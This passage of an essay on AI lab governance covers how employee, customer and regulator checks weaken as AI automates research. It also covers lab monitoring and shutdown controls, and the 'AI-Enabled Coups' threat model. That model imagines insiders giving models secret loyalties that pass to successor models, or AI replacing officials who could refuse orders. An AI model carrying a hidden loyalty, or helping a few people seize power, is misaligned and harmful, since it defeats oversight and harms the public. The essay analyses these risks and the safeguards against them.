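Both companies now describe their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond the law. This separation may let a lab relax a voluntary promise without changing the document that a regulator checks.

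### When AI does the research

Employees can limit a lab's leaders by threatening to quit, because the lab needs them to build models. In 2023, OpenAI's board agreed to bring back Sam Altman as CEO after most employees threatened to leave. Suppose AI did 80% of a lab's research and needed no supervision. If half the researchers left, the lab would lose only about 10% of its output, compared with half if people did all the work, so a threat to resign would put much less pressure on its leaders.

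AI labs still need their researchers. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. If those people left, the company might lose that work too, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers.

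Employees also need to know what is happening before they can object. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to give the complete version of each risk report to all staff with regular clearance. The policy now requires it to give that version to at least 200 people, or about 4% of the workforce in September. Other staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. Anthropic wants to protect very sensitive information as it grows, and has good reason to after the break-ins of 2026, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a bad decision.

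Customers are a check only on models they can buy. If a lab keeps its best model for internal use, customers can't find its faults or refuse to pay for it. The lab might do this if using the model for research were worth more than selling it. For now, Anthropic's bills for chips and data centres give it a strong reason to keep selling its models. Customers would be a weaker check if a lab's AI could earn money in other ways, such as by developing drugs or trading shares, or if investors were willing to pay for years of research without sales.

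The February version of Anthropic's policy requires risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic says these must cover any internal model that carries out large-scale research entirely by itself. If AI speeds up research as much as some people in the industry expect, a model could help build its successor between two reports.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use. IT之家 adds that OpenAI can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. These controls restrain the models more than the executives. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI oversees safety decisions, but outsiders would learn of a disagreement only if someone made it public.

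### The risk of a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to the most extreme case. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. The paper argues that AI systems able to do those jobs would remove that check. This is a forecast about systems much more capable than today's, and no lab leader is known to have tried to use AI to seize power.

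"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or a company could replace people with AI that obeys only the person in charge. Someone inside a lab could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the models it helps to build. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

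All three are easier if one lab is far ahead, because nobody else has AI good enough to detect or resist the attempt. The lead Greenblatt wants a lab to use for safety would also make a seizure of power more likely to succeed. Close rivals reduce this danger but make the race worse. A leader would still have to overcome governments, armies and the suppliers of the lab's computing power, which is a reason to think a lead of a few months wouldn't be enough.

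Davidson and his co-authors want labs to train models to refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and to avoid giving a few people sole access to the strongest systems. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that, once AI can automate research, labs have controls that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on internal use. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people as well as models. But the controls on the chief executive are among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.
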